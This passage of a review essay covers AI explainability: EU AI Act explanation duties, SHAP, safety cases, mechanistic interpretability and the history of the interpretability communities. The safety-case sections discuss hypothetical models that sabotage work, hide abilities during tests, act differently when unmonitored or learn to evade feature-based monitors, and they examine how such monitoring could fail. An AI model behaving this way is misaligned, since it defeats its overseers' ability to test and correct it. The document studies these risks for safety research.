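Article 86 requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An applicant can use the GDPR if the bank's network refuses the loan by itself, but may need Article 86 if a loan officer makes the decision with the help of the network's score. The boundary between these cases is unclear because the Court of Justice held, in an earlier case about the German credit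 agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC says these explanations should help people challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions. An explanation of one refusal can expose a mistake, such as a wrong income figure. It will rarely expose discrimination, because detecting discrimination usually requires comparing applicants, as Tripathy and Buckmann did with paired mortgage applications. The applicant cannot make that comparison herself, but Article 77 allows national bodies that enforce equality law to obtain the documents that companies produce under the Act.

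Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who work with the system. Providers must make it transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also design it so that staff can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Experiments have found this bias, and explanations alone do not reliably prevent it.

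### Whether SHAP would do

Researchers disagree about which methods could meet these duties. Sovrano and colleagues rated ten XAI methods on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then weighted the ratings by how strongly each provision requires each property. SHAP ranked first for every provision, with overall scores of 0.80 out of 1 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Article 11.

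These ratings look too generous. Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP full marks for capturing every input that influences an output, but in the XOR example SHAP assigns zero to inputs that can reverse the output. The ratings are also judgements rather than measurements. ChatGPT produced the first version, and the researchers revised every rating after reading the literature. They say a high rating does not prove compliance. They compared only methods that work on any type of model, which excludes mechanistic methods.

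Günther and colleagues are more doubtful that SHAP scores mean much on their own. They designed a card for a doctor who wants to know how a patient's age affects a model's diagnosis. Software takes the 50 patients most similar to this one, changes each one's age, and shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If these are far apart, the card includes a warning not to read the SHAP chart as showing the effect of age. They argue that such cards could help providers meet Article 13. That seems more convincing than relying on SHAP alone, because Article 13 also requires providers to describe the system's limits.

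### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. The reasons it gives include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Articles 11, 13 and 14 will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

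The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that installs its network in early 2027 and hardly changes it might therefore never have to comply.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different part of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for member states, explains that the article may already apply but has no practical effect, because no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules start. The slides describe the proposed amendment, but the final version postpones the same rules, so the reasoning still holds. For now, our applicant has to rely on the GDPR.

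### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the 2026 amendment did not postpone these rules. They began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering. These duties concern the whole model and call mainly for presence claims, such as that a model can help someone build a weapon. A provider that finds nothing in its tests and concludes that the danger is small comes close to making an absence claim.

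Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Those who sign it write a safety framework and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code gives providers a fairly wide choice of evaluation methods, including benchmarks and adversarial testing, and does not require them to identify circuits. Its examples of safety measures include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. Compact proofs would provide such guarantees, but researchers cannot yet produce them for models of this size.

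### Pilots, engineers and accident investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides explanations by recipient more explicitly in Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI. "Operational explainability" is for people using a system in flight or in a control room, and the paper places it under human factors. "Development and post-ops explainability" is for engineers who build and certify the system and for those who examine it after an operation, and the paper places it under AI assurance.

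The second category does not fit the usual division between local explanations for lay people and global ones for experts. An engineer certifying a collision-warning system needs to know how it behaves across many situations. An accident investigator may want to know why it gave no warning on one flight. She is asking about a single output, but needs far more technical detail than the pilot did and has months to study it.

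Her work also depends on records of what the system received and did. For AI agents that carry out long tasks, the 2026 paper *Trustworthy Agentic AI* similarly expects companies to comply with explanation duties mainly by reconstructing the agent's inputs, actions, approvals and results, and less by presenting its written reasoning.

EASA's division is guidance, not law, and the agency is still revising its approach. It has released a proposed Issue 3, which covers more types of AI, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026), a conference paper for September, still described that version as proposed. Formal rules are also at the proposal stage. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), from the aviation news service AIN, reports that the agency opened its first consultation in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026.

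### What regulators receive

The right to have one decision explained belongs mainly to the person affected, so pairing local explanations with regulators is misleading. Regulators enforce that right and may examine a single decision when someone complains, as the Austrian authority did for CK. But the information that companies must prepare for regulators is mostly about whole systems and models. It is closer in scope to what mechanistic researchers want to provide than to a counterfactual explaining one applicant's loan decision.

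None of these provisions expressly requires a company to reverse engineer its model. Annex IV comes closest, because it requires providers to document the system's general logic and the relevance of its parameters. On a strict reading, a trained network's logic includes whatever it has learned, and finding that out would require research on its internals. On a looser reading, a provider could describe the network's architecture, its training data and what it was trained to predict, without knowing what it learned. Authorities will probably have to accept the looser reading, since nobody can yet meet the strict one for a large network.

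The AI Office could go further in individual cases. The 2026 amendment lets it order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to," the AI systems it supervises. That wording is broad enough to cover a request for a mechanistic account, but a company without one could offer only test results and a description of the design.

### Whether a mechanistic finding would count

Mechanistic findings could still help companies meet several duties. If a provider found that an airport scanner's model had neurons that respond to written labels, it could use the instructions required by Article 13 to warn deployers about this weakness. A provider of a general-purpose model could use evidence of a hidden capability in its risk assessment under Article 55. Behavioural tests might support the same warnings, and the Act does not favour either kind of evidence.

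An authority would still have to judge whether the finding was sound. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard way to check its experiments, so people who might use the results in medicine or finance cannot certify them. They cite the two conflicting accounts of group-operation networks, both of which passed peer review before Wu, Jaburi and colleagues reconciled them. They suggest checks such as running a method on a random network, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps, and testing an explanation on inputs not used to produce it.

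Technical standards may affect which methods providers choose. Günther and colleagues note that a provider who follows the Act's official standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. European standards bodies are still writing these standards. If they specify how to check feature attributions but not circuits, providers will have a reason to use attributions even where an authority would learn more from a circuit.

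The claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would be the hardest for an authority to accept. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the problem of credibly showing this with interpretability as "largely unsolved", even when the model's weights are public. A bank can answer our applicant without solving that problem, but the provider of a highly capable model may have to make the best argument it can from incomplete evidence, which is the purpose of a safety case.

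## Explanations as evidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers now write them for aircraft, cars and medical devices. Researchers have also proposed them for AI, and some of these proposals use explanations of a model as evidence.

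### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the main claim, for example that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The scope is the context in which the claim holds, such as who can use the system and with what safeguards. The evidence includes test results, proofs and expert judgements. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones and explains why the evidence supports each.

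With this structure, a reviewer can check whether the smaller claims together imply the main claim and whether each has enough evidence. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer. A heatmap that looks sensible is of little use here until someone states which claim it supports and why the method that produced it can be trusted.

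Safety cases became popular after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, though there is little empirical evidence that they are. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review.

### A model for taking patients off ventilators

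*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents part of a safety case for a model that advises intensive-care doctors by predicting whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long causes the patient needless discomfort and prolongs the risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the model's predictions are timely.

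To choose a model, the team trained six types on a public collection of intensive-care records and scored each on how well it separated the two groups of patients, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923. Logistic regression, the best of the models that people can read directly, scored 0.827. The team chose the network because of this gap, and used explanation methods to make up for its opacity.

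Some patients in the records needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal. Doctors may have removed it too early, in which case the model could learn the same mistake from these records. The team trained one version of the network with these failed removals and one without, then randomly picked a test patient on whom the two versions disagreed. The version trained without the failed removals correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator.

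To find out why the other version was wrong, the team used influence functions, which estimate how each training case affected a prediction without retraining the model. The influence of training patient z on test patient t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the model's error on a patient, ∇L is the slope of that error with respect to the weights, and H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. If I(z, t) is positive, giving patient z more weight in training would increase the error on patient t. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients were failed removals, and among the most influential failed removals, more were harmful than helpful. The team excluded them all from the training data.

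This is weak evidence for the decision because it explains one prediction, and accuracy changed only slightly between the two versions. The version trained with the failed removals may have been better on other patients. The team could have counted which version was right more often when the two disagreed, without any explanation method. Influence functions add a plausible reason for the difference, and doctors can use them to find the few training records most worth checking by hand.

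To check what the model relies on, the team next used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method that compares each neuron's activation on a patient with its activation on a reference input. The reference was an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value for every input. On average across all patients, the most important of the 25 inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians found this ranking reasonable, and it largely matched a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

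The ranking has another possible explanation. Doctors choose the ventilator's mode, and some modes are unsuitable for a patient who is starting to breathe unaided. A change of mode may therefore show that doctors are already preparing to remove the tube. If the network had learned to recognise these preparations, its attributions would look just as sensible, but its advice would add little to what doctors already knew. Testing the network only on the hours before such a change would help distinguish the two explanations.

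The low score for ethnicity is also weaker evidence than it seems, since an input can score zero even when changing it would reverse the output, as in the XOR example. The team could have tested for reliance on ethnicity directly by changing each patient's recorded ethnicity and rerunning the network.

A robust model keeps the same prediction when its input changes slightly. Jia and colleagues tested this for a 78-year-old woman who, according to the network, should stay on the ventilator. They generated three counterfactual explanations, which are altered versions of her record that reversed the prediction. The smallest change involved five of the 25 inputs, so they concluded that the prediction was robust for her.

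The inference does not quite work. If x is her record, x′ is a counterfactual and d measures distance, then finding x′ shows only that

distance to the nearest reversal ≤ d(x, x′).

A claim of robustness needs a guarantee that no change smaller than a given size would reverse the model's output. The counterfactuals don't provide one, because the software might have missed a smaller change. All three lowered the same pressure setting, recorded a successful breathing test and changed the ventilator's mode, so it would have been worth testing those three changes alone.

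### Where the explanations enter the argument

Jia and colleagues present the safety case as a tree in a standard notation, with claims branching into smaller claims and ending in evidence. They divide the main claim, that the model meets the requirement for timely predictions, into claims about each stage of development.

| Stage | Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a type of model | Accuracy of six types | The choice weighs performance against explainability |
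| Training | Influence functions | The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement |
| Validation | DeepLIFT | The model's predictions rest on clinically valid factors |
| Validation | Counterfactual explanations | The model is robust |

For DeepLIFT and the counterfactuals, the tree contains one claim that the method was a reasonable choice and another about what the method found. This is good practice because it lets a reviewer object to the method itself. The tree also shows that the claims about data quality and software correctness have no evidence yet. The team marked the robustness claim as unfinished because they had examined only one patient.

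Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot establish safety by themselves, partly because researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods. Published comparisons of the same methods have produced different results. An explanation produced after training also cannot match the model completely; if it did, it could replace the model. Explanations describe what a model does without showing that its behavior is right, so clinicians still have to judge whether the factors it uses are appropriate. The model would probably need clinical trials as well.

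The last of these reasons would still apply even if explanations were perfect. A model could use all the right facts about a patient and still combine them badly. Reverse engineering might reveal how it combined them, but someone would need medical knowledge to recognise the mistake.

### What frontier models would require

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its safety case must cover far more uses than the ventilator model's, and Buhl and colleagues expected the first such cases to rely on inability arguments. The developer identifies the abilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and presents tests in which the model lacked them.

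This argument fails once a model has the abilities. The developer must then argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing serious harm, that the model would reliably refrain from causing it, or that other trustworthy AI systems have judged the model safe. Behavioural evidence may also become less reliable, since a model might act differently to pass a test. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect safety cases to depend increasingly on understanding models' internal mechanisms. They add that even developers lacked this understanding in 2024, and that it was unclear whether mechanistic interpretability would produce robust evidence.

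Anthropic published three sketches of such safety cases in the same year. They concern an imaginary model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and might also sabotage its developer's work, hide its abilities during tests, or undermine the systems that monitor it. All the evidence is hypothetical, and Anthropic says none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

The first sketch relies on model internals. The developer trains sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer and looks for features related to sabotage. Some are of moderate concern, such as deception, and others of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. The developer monitors these features whenever anyone uses the model, and ends the session if one of high concern activates. If that happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model.

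To check whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested, the developer gives it the same task with two introductions. In one, the developer tells the model that the task is a test, and in the other, that it is talking to a real person without monitoring. Each time, the developer adjusts an internal feature related to truth so that the model acts as if it believed the introduction. A model that hides its abilities in tests should do better when it acts as if nobody is monitoring it.

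### How a developer would check the alarm

Most of the first sketch is about evidence that the monitoring works. The developer trains three models to misbehave in plausible ways. Features of concern must activate every time these models misbehave and stay inactive in harmless situations, and switching off the features must prevent the misbehaviour. In a further test, one team tries to hide a harmful model and another tries to detect it, much as in the auditing games.

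The hardest requirement is to show that the search has not missed an important feature. Anthropic suggests an argument based on training data. Suppose that someone needs at least n examples to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, and that the search needs k examples to learn the corresponding feature. If the developer runs the search on a share p of the model's training data, it will meet about pn of those examples, so it needs

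p ≥ k / n.

For instance, if planting the behaviour takes 500 examples and learning the feature takes 100, a fifth of the data should be enough. The argument assumes that a harmful tendency needs more examples to arise naturally than to be planted on purpose. Anthropic doubts that the real numbers would make such a search practical. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders recovered few of the rare features, which is another reason for doubt.

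Anthropic lists other ways the sketch could fail. A feature for harmful intentions might activate whenever the model writes about a fictional villain. Features might change meaning during a long conversation. Adjusting the truth feature might produce such unusual activations that the model no longer behaves normally. Real misalignment might also work differently from anything in the three test models.

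The developer in this sketch needs a reliable alarm and does not have to reverse engineer the model. Anthropic does not claim that the features correctly describe the model's computation, and says that simple probes could replace them in a similar argument. The sketch includes circuits only as a possible improvement, which could help because the same feature may be harmless in one circuit and dangerous in another.

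The second sketch depends even less on internals. If a catastrophe would require a misaligned model, its probability is

P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe given misaligned).

The developer assumes that the model may be hostile and uses monitoring and restrictions to keep the second factor small, rather than showing that the first factor is small. Probes still have a minor role in checking whether the model could tell the developer's simulated situations from real ones. In the third sketch, the developer looks for ways training could make a model hostile and tries to rule them out one at a time.

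### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. Engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Most proposals for frontier models focus instead on whether to release a finished model. They contrast this with aviation, where an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

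They propose that developers first list hazards, then remove each one if possible and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity. For example, information about weapons in the training data could give a model dangerous knowledge. If the developer cannot remove all of it, further training can teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and additional safeguards can reduce the risk further. Someone in the company then has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. In their example safety case, each hazard has separate evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

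They also find mistakes in published examples. In one, evidence follows the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them. A reviewer of evidence from model internals would need such an argument even more, because it is seldom obvious what an active feature or a probe that doesn't fire implies about harm.

The criticism is fair for much of this work, but less so for Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting the safety case during development and updating it after release. Anthropic's first sketch also constrains development by requiring that the developer never use the monitored features in training, since the model might then learn to avoid activating them and the alarm would stop working.

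Explanations would also be more useful if work on them started earlier. The ventilator team examined the training data in time to change it, whereas the alarm in Anthropic's sketch can only catch a model that already exists. Feakins and colleagues give mechanistic interpretability a fairly modest role, as a source of qualitative understanding that can inform reasoning about risks. That understanding would help engineers identify hazards, but it would not show that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues hope for more, since they want evidence that still holds when a model's behaviour cannot be trusted.

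### Internal evidence about released models

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. Buhl and colleagues say that system cards arguably already contain inability arguments, and Feakins and colleagues say that they contain an implicit account of how developers reduced each risk. Neither group treats a system card as a complete safety case.

Researchers have applied internal evidence mainly to evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet as its main example. Anthropic's researchers adjusted the model's activations to change its awareness of being tested, and this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

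An experiment of this kind can change what a developer is entitled to conclude. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but in 5% when researchers suppress its representation of being tested. The developer should then not rely on the 1% figure, because some of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test. If the rate stays at 1%, it is less likely that the good behaviour depended on this recognition.

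It remains possible, because the model may represent the same thing in another way that the researchers left untouched. The adjustment may also affect the model's behaviour for unrelated reasons, as Anthropic warns in its sketch. The result therefore applies only to one representation in the tests that the researchers ran, and does not rule out hidden motives in general.

### Where mechanistic analysis is most needed

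Barez and colleagues identify four situations in which mechanistic methods are most needed:

- finding intentions that a model's outputs do not reveal, such as deception;
- understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour;
- verifying that a model lacks a capability;
- giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the kinds of input that researchers have tested.

The second hardly needs an argument, since describing a mechanism requires studying it. Behavioural tests handle the other three problems badly, but this does not mean that mechanistic methods can already solve them. In AuditBench, tools that used only outputs were better at finding hidden behaviours than mechanistic tools. Compact proofs give guarantees for every input, but only in small networks. No one has yet shown that a large model lacks a capability.

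Barez and colleagues write that many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested". Caution is warranted because finding a mechanism does not always enable researchers to control it, and because interventions often fail on unfamiliar inputs. Steering vectors, for example, are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A vector that reduces abusive language on standard tests may stop working on new slang, and the developer gets no warning when this happens.

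Incomplete coverage is a particular danger for safety cases. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception, and reports that there is none. The circuit could be in the other 70%. The example is also optimistic in assuming that the team knows its coverage, because nobody has a good way to measure what share of a model's computation they have explained.

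A similar problem arises when researchers search a simplified copy of a model, such as a transcoder, because a mechanism missing from the copy may still exist in the original. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report exactly what they searched, for example that they found no deception circuit among the tenth of connections with the highest attribution scores. A reviewer could accept that report as evidence, but most of the claim that the model has no deception circuit would remain unsupported.

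Barez and colleagues also ask whether anyone would need mechanistic understanding if other methods could guarantee safety. A safety case would not need it, since a proven limit on harm would be enough. Better training might also remove some of the failures that now seem to require looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues still expect mechanistic analysis to be indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

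### The dispute over complete understanding

Many researchers have hoped that interpretability would expose deceptive AI, because such a system could tell its developers what they wanted to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda once accepted this argument and now rejects it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he predicts that current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems.

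Nanda objects that people hold behavioural tests and interpretability to different standards. They are right that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but they overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. He points out that models store many concepts in overlapping patterns of activation, and that the best tools for separating them make errors. These problems would prevent confident conclusions even if models never tried to hide anything.

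Nanda still considers interpretability worth funding as one layer of defence among several. The value of an extra layer depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal monitor misses 30%. If the failures are independent, the two methods together miss 6%. If every dangerous model that passes the tests also gets past the monitor, they miss 20% and the monitor adds nothing. A safety case that combines the two would therefore need evidence about how their failures overlap, as well as each method's error rate.

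Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes the hope of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. Taken literally, these figures show why this would help more with some claims than with others. If the tools cover a dangerous concept, and each use of it gives them a separate 90% chance of noticing, they will almost certainly notice it within a few uses. But they will never notice the tenth of concepts that they do not cover. After k uses, the chance of having missed a given concept is

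0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ

which never falls below 10%, however long the monitoring continues. Such a tool would therefore be much more useful for presence claims than for absence claims.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has accordingly moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems that matter directly for safety, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which can be tested now and resemble problems that researchers expect to face later. The auditing game with a hidden objective is an example. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading a model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develops new ones only if those fail. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring" technique that works.

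Others still defend the goal of complete understanding. Barez and colleagues summarise Gao's 2025 argument that partial understanding cannot guarantee the safety of future systems because it cannot rule out hidden failures. Gao admits that current tools fall far short, and proposes starting with fairly loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve. One measure is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, which researchers can test by intervening on the circuit. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal differently, arguing that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's discoveries would be useful.

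Gao is right about absence claims, at least where nobody can show by other means that the unexplained parts of a model are harmless. But this is a point about what complete understanding would achieve, and it is no reason to expect that researchers will reach that understanding. The comparison with Newton is a good argument for funding basic research, but a developer could not cite it in a safety case.

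Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by training models whose internal workings are easier to understand from the start. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether this can lead to complete understanding. Until some method achieves that, the pragmatic programme is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, provided the developer claims no more than the evidence supports. If release depends on showing that no dangerous mechanism exists, the pragmatic programme offers no substitute for that evidence, and the developer would have to limit the harm another way or delay the release.

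### What each approach can support

The table compares the two approaches for each kind of claim. Explaining outputs includes changing an input and running the model again, and comparing explanations across many cases. Reverse engineering includes any study that tests its conclusions about internal parts by intervening on those parts.

| Claim | Approach | Can support now | Could support in principle | Cannot support |
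|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-case | Explaining outputs | That changing a named factor would have changed this output | The same for any factor that someone can name and change | How the model computed the output |
| Single-case | Reverse engineering | Some of the steps behind some outputs | Every step behind any output | That the output was correct or fair |
| Reliance | Explaining outputs | Reliance on a named factor over the inputs tested, and sometimes on a factor nobody had suspected | Non-reliance over a whole population, if someone can test every relevant change | Non-reliance on the basis of low attribution scores alone |
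| Reliance | Reverse engineering | Why a model relies on a factor, in a few well-studied cases | Predictions of reliance on new kinds of input | Non-reliance because one mechanism is inactive, when others may do the same work |
| Presence | Explaining outputs | That a model has a capability or habit that appears in its outputs | The same for anything that some input would bring out | Which internal mechanism is responsible |
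| Presence | Reverse engineering | Particular features and circuits, and some planted objectives | Mechanisms that no test has yet triggered | That the mechanism found is the only one of its kind |
| Absence | Explaining outputs | Nothing | Nothing, unless a mechanism would always show in the outputs and someone could test every input | Absence of a mechanism that the tested inputs leave inactive |
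| Absence | Reverse engineering | For large models, only that a stated search found nothing | Absence, if an account covers the whole model and its errors are known to be harmless | Absence on the basis of a partial search or a simplified copy |
| Bound | Explaining outputs | The range over which advice to one person holds, for simple models | The same for large networks, with a proof | A guarantee based on a sample of inputs |
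| Bound | Reverse engineering | Minimum accuracy of small networks on exactly defined tasks | Limits on the behaviour of large models | A limit on harm that nobody can define precisely |

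## Why the two communities stand apart: history, publications and people who crossed

Researchers who explain single outputs and researchers who reverse engineer whole models tend to have different training, publication venues and funders. They may be separate because their aims differ, or they may have much the same aims but belong to communities that formed separately. If separate formation alone can keep the communities apart, their separation is not good evidence that their aims differ.

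### What each explanation predicts

If different aims keep the two communities apart, researchers with the same aim should read each other's papers and reuse each other's methods, whichever community they come from. If social separation keeps them apart, researchers with the same aim should start doing so only once they share venues, funders or training.

| Situation | If aims explain the distance | If community explains the distance |
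|---|---|---|
| Two groups share an aim but not venues, funders or training | They are close | They stay apart |
| Two groups begin to share venues but keep different aims | They stay apart | They draw closer |
| A group changes its aim but keeps its venues and funders | It moves towards groups with its new aim | It stays near its old colleagues |

Real cases are rarely this clear, because researchers' aims and communities are related. Someone may join a forum because she worries about dangerous AI, or join for another reason and start to worry there. "The same aim" is also ambiguous, since two researchers can share an immediate aim but not an ultimate one. For example, both may want to know how a language model handles grammar, one to understand language and the other to prevent a disaster.

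### A name to set circuits apart from saliency maps

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in 2020, in a series of articles on circuits that he and others at OpenAI wrote for Distill. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Olah has since confirmed he chose the term to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant way to interpret image classifiers. Researchers were growing sceptical of these maps, and Adebayo and colleagues had published their tests of them with random weights in 2018.

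The term therefore began as a distinction between methods. Some saliency maps hardly changed when a network's weights were randomized, so anyone who wanted to know what a network had learned had good reason to try something else, whether they were concerned about loan applicants or catastrophes. The term's origin supports a limited version of the aims explanation, in which Olah wanted to understand a network's weights while most saliency researchers wanted to explain its outputs. It gives much less support to the idea that concern for safety caused the split.

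Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the circuits programme both new and important in computer vision. Vision also dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra examined the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that over three times as many referred to the main vision conference as to any of the main conferences on language processing. Researchers who studied language models were therefore easy to overlook.

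### Two groups studying the same language models

In 2021 the circuits researchers, several of whom had moved to Anthropic, turned to language models. By then, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing studies of the linguistic structure inside neural networks since at least 2016. They used probes, attention patterns and the activations of single neurons, and they had argued at length about whether a property that correlates with an activation is one the model uses. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, gave interpretability its own track.

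Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers brought a different culture, not a different methodology. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they thought that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. The training programme MATS, which began in 2021 with support from a charity concerned with existential risk, became a key route into the field. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their results on the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the wider AI alignment community advised against publishing at all, in case the results helped people build dangerous systems. Popular beginners' guides often started their language model reading lists with papers from 2021 or 2022, so students who followed them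 could easily miss earlier work.

The groups clashed when mechanistic researchers began to submit papers to academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, complained that a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations omitted about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Others joked that mechanistic researchers were reinventing probes again. The ignorance was mutual, since many NLP researchers didn't know the forums existed.

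Nobody found a way to separate the groups by method. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, a paper that uses it to locate facts in a model before editing them. He also credited the technique to ROME, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

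This history fits the community explanation well. The groups had similar immediate aims and methods, and they stayed apart while their venues and training were separate. The aims explanation helps to explain who joined the forums, since many on one side feared a catastrophe and many on the other were interested in language. But this difference in ultimate aims does not explain the missing baselines, because a researcher who fears a catastrophe needs a strong baseline at least as much as a linguist does.

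Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence is less systematic than their argument. They draw on social media posts, guides and a panel discussion, and they assign papers to a community by the lead authors' background and connections. A critic could probably collect posts that made the two groups look friendlier. But the specific omissions are easy to check, and Olah, Nanda and Belinkov all discussed the paper with Saphra and Wiegreffe.

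Kowalska and Kwaśnicka retell this history and describe the two groups as united by the goal of AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead credit both groups with curiosity, social responsibility and a wish for better tools, and associate the fear of catastrophe mainly with the mechanistic group.

### How far the case extends to XAI

The NLP researchers in this history also looked inside models, so they are a good test of the community explanation, but they don't represent XAI well. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not compare mechanistic researchers with people who write counterfactual explanations for loan applicants or test heatmaps with doctors. The aims of that work are further from reverse engineering, so a difference in aims might separate these groups from mechanistic researchers even if it did not separate the NLP researchers from them.

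The case shows that separate institutions can be enough to make people who study the same models with similar tools overlook each other's work for several years. Mechanistic researchers might overlook XAI for the same reason, so we can't infer from the lack of contact alone whether the two communities' aims differ.

It also shows that some of the barriers had nothing to do with what researchers hoped to learn about models. Even after mechanistic researchers started publishing, they continued to prefer general machine-learning conferences and their own new workshops, partly because of the ACL's policy on preprints, the drafts that researchers post before peer review. The ACL has since changed that policy.

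XAI is similarly divided between researchers who develop explanation methods and researchers who test them on people. Both groups say they want to help users, but they don't share standards. Moshkovitz and colleagues found few user studies at machine-learning conferences and point out that they are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction. They suspect that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because these are slow and expensive. This divide is some evidence against the view that research communities stand apart because their aims differ, unless the developers' real aim is to publish new methods.

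### Casper's critique and the replies to it

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made a broader complaint than the NLP researchers had. *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (Casper, 2023) describes the people who study interpretability for AI safety as a small community, concentrated in a few places and held together by personal relationships and the Alignment Forum. Casper had often heard its members advise beginners to start projects instead of reading the literature. He and others had recently surveyed methods for studying the insides of networks, and of the survey's 21 subsections, only one covered circuits and only four relied significantly on work by the safety community.

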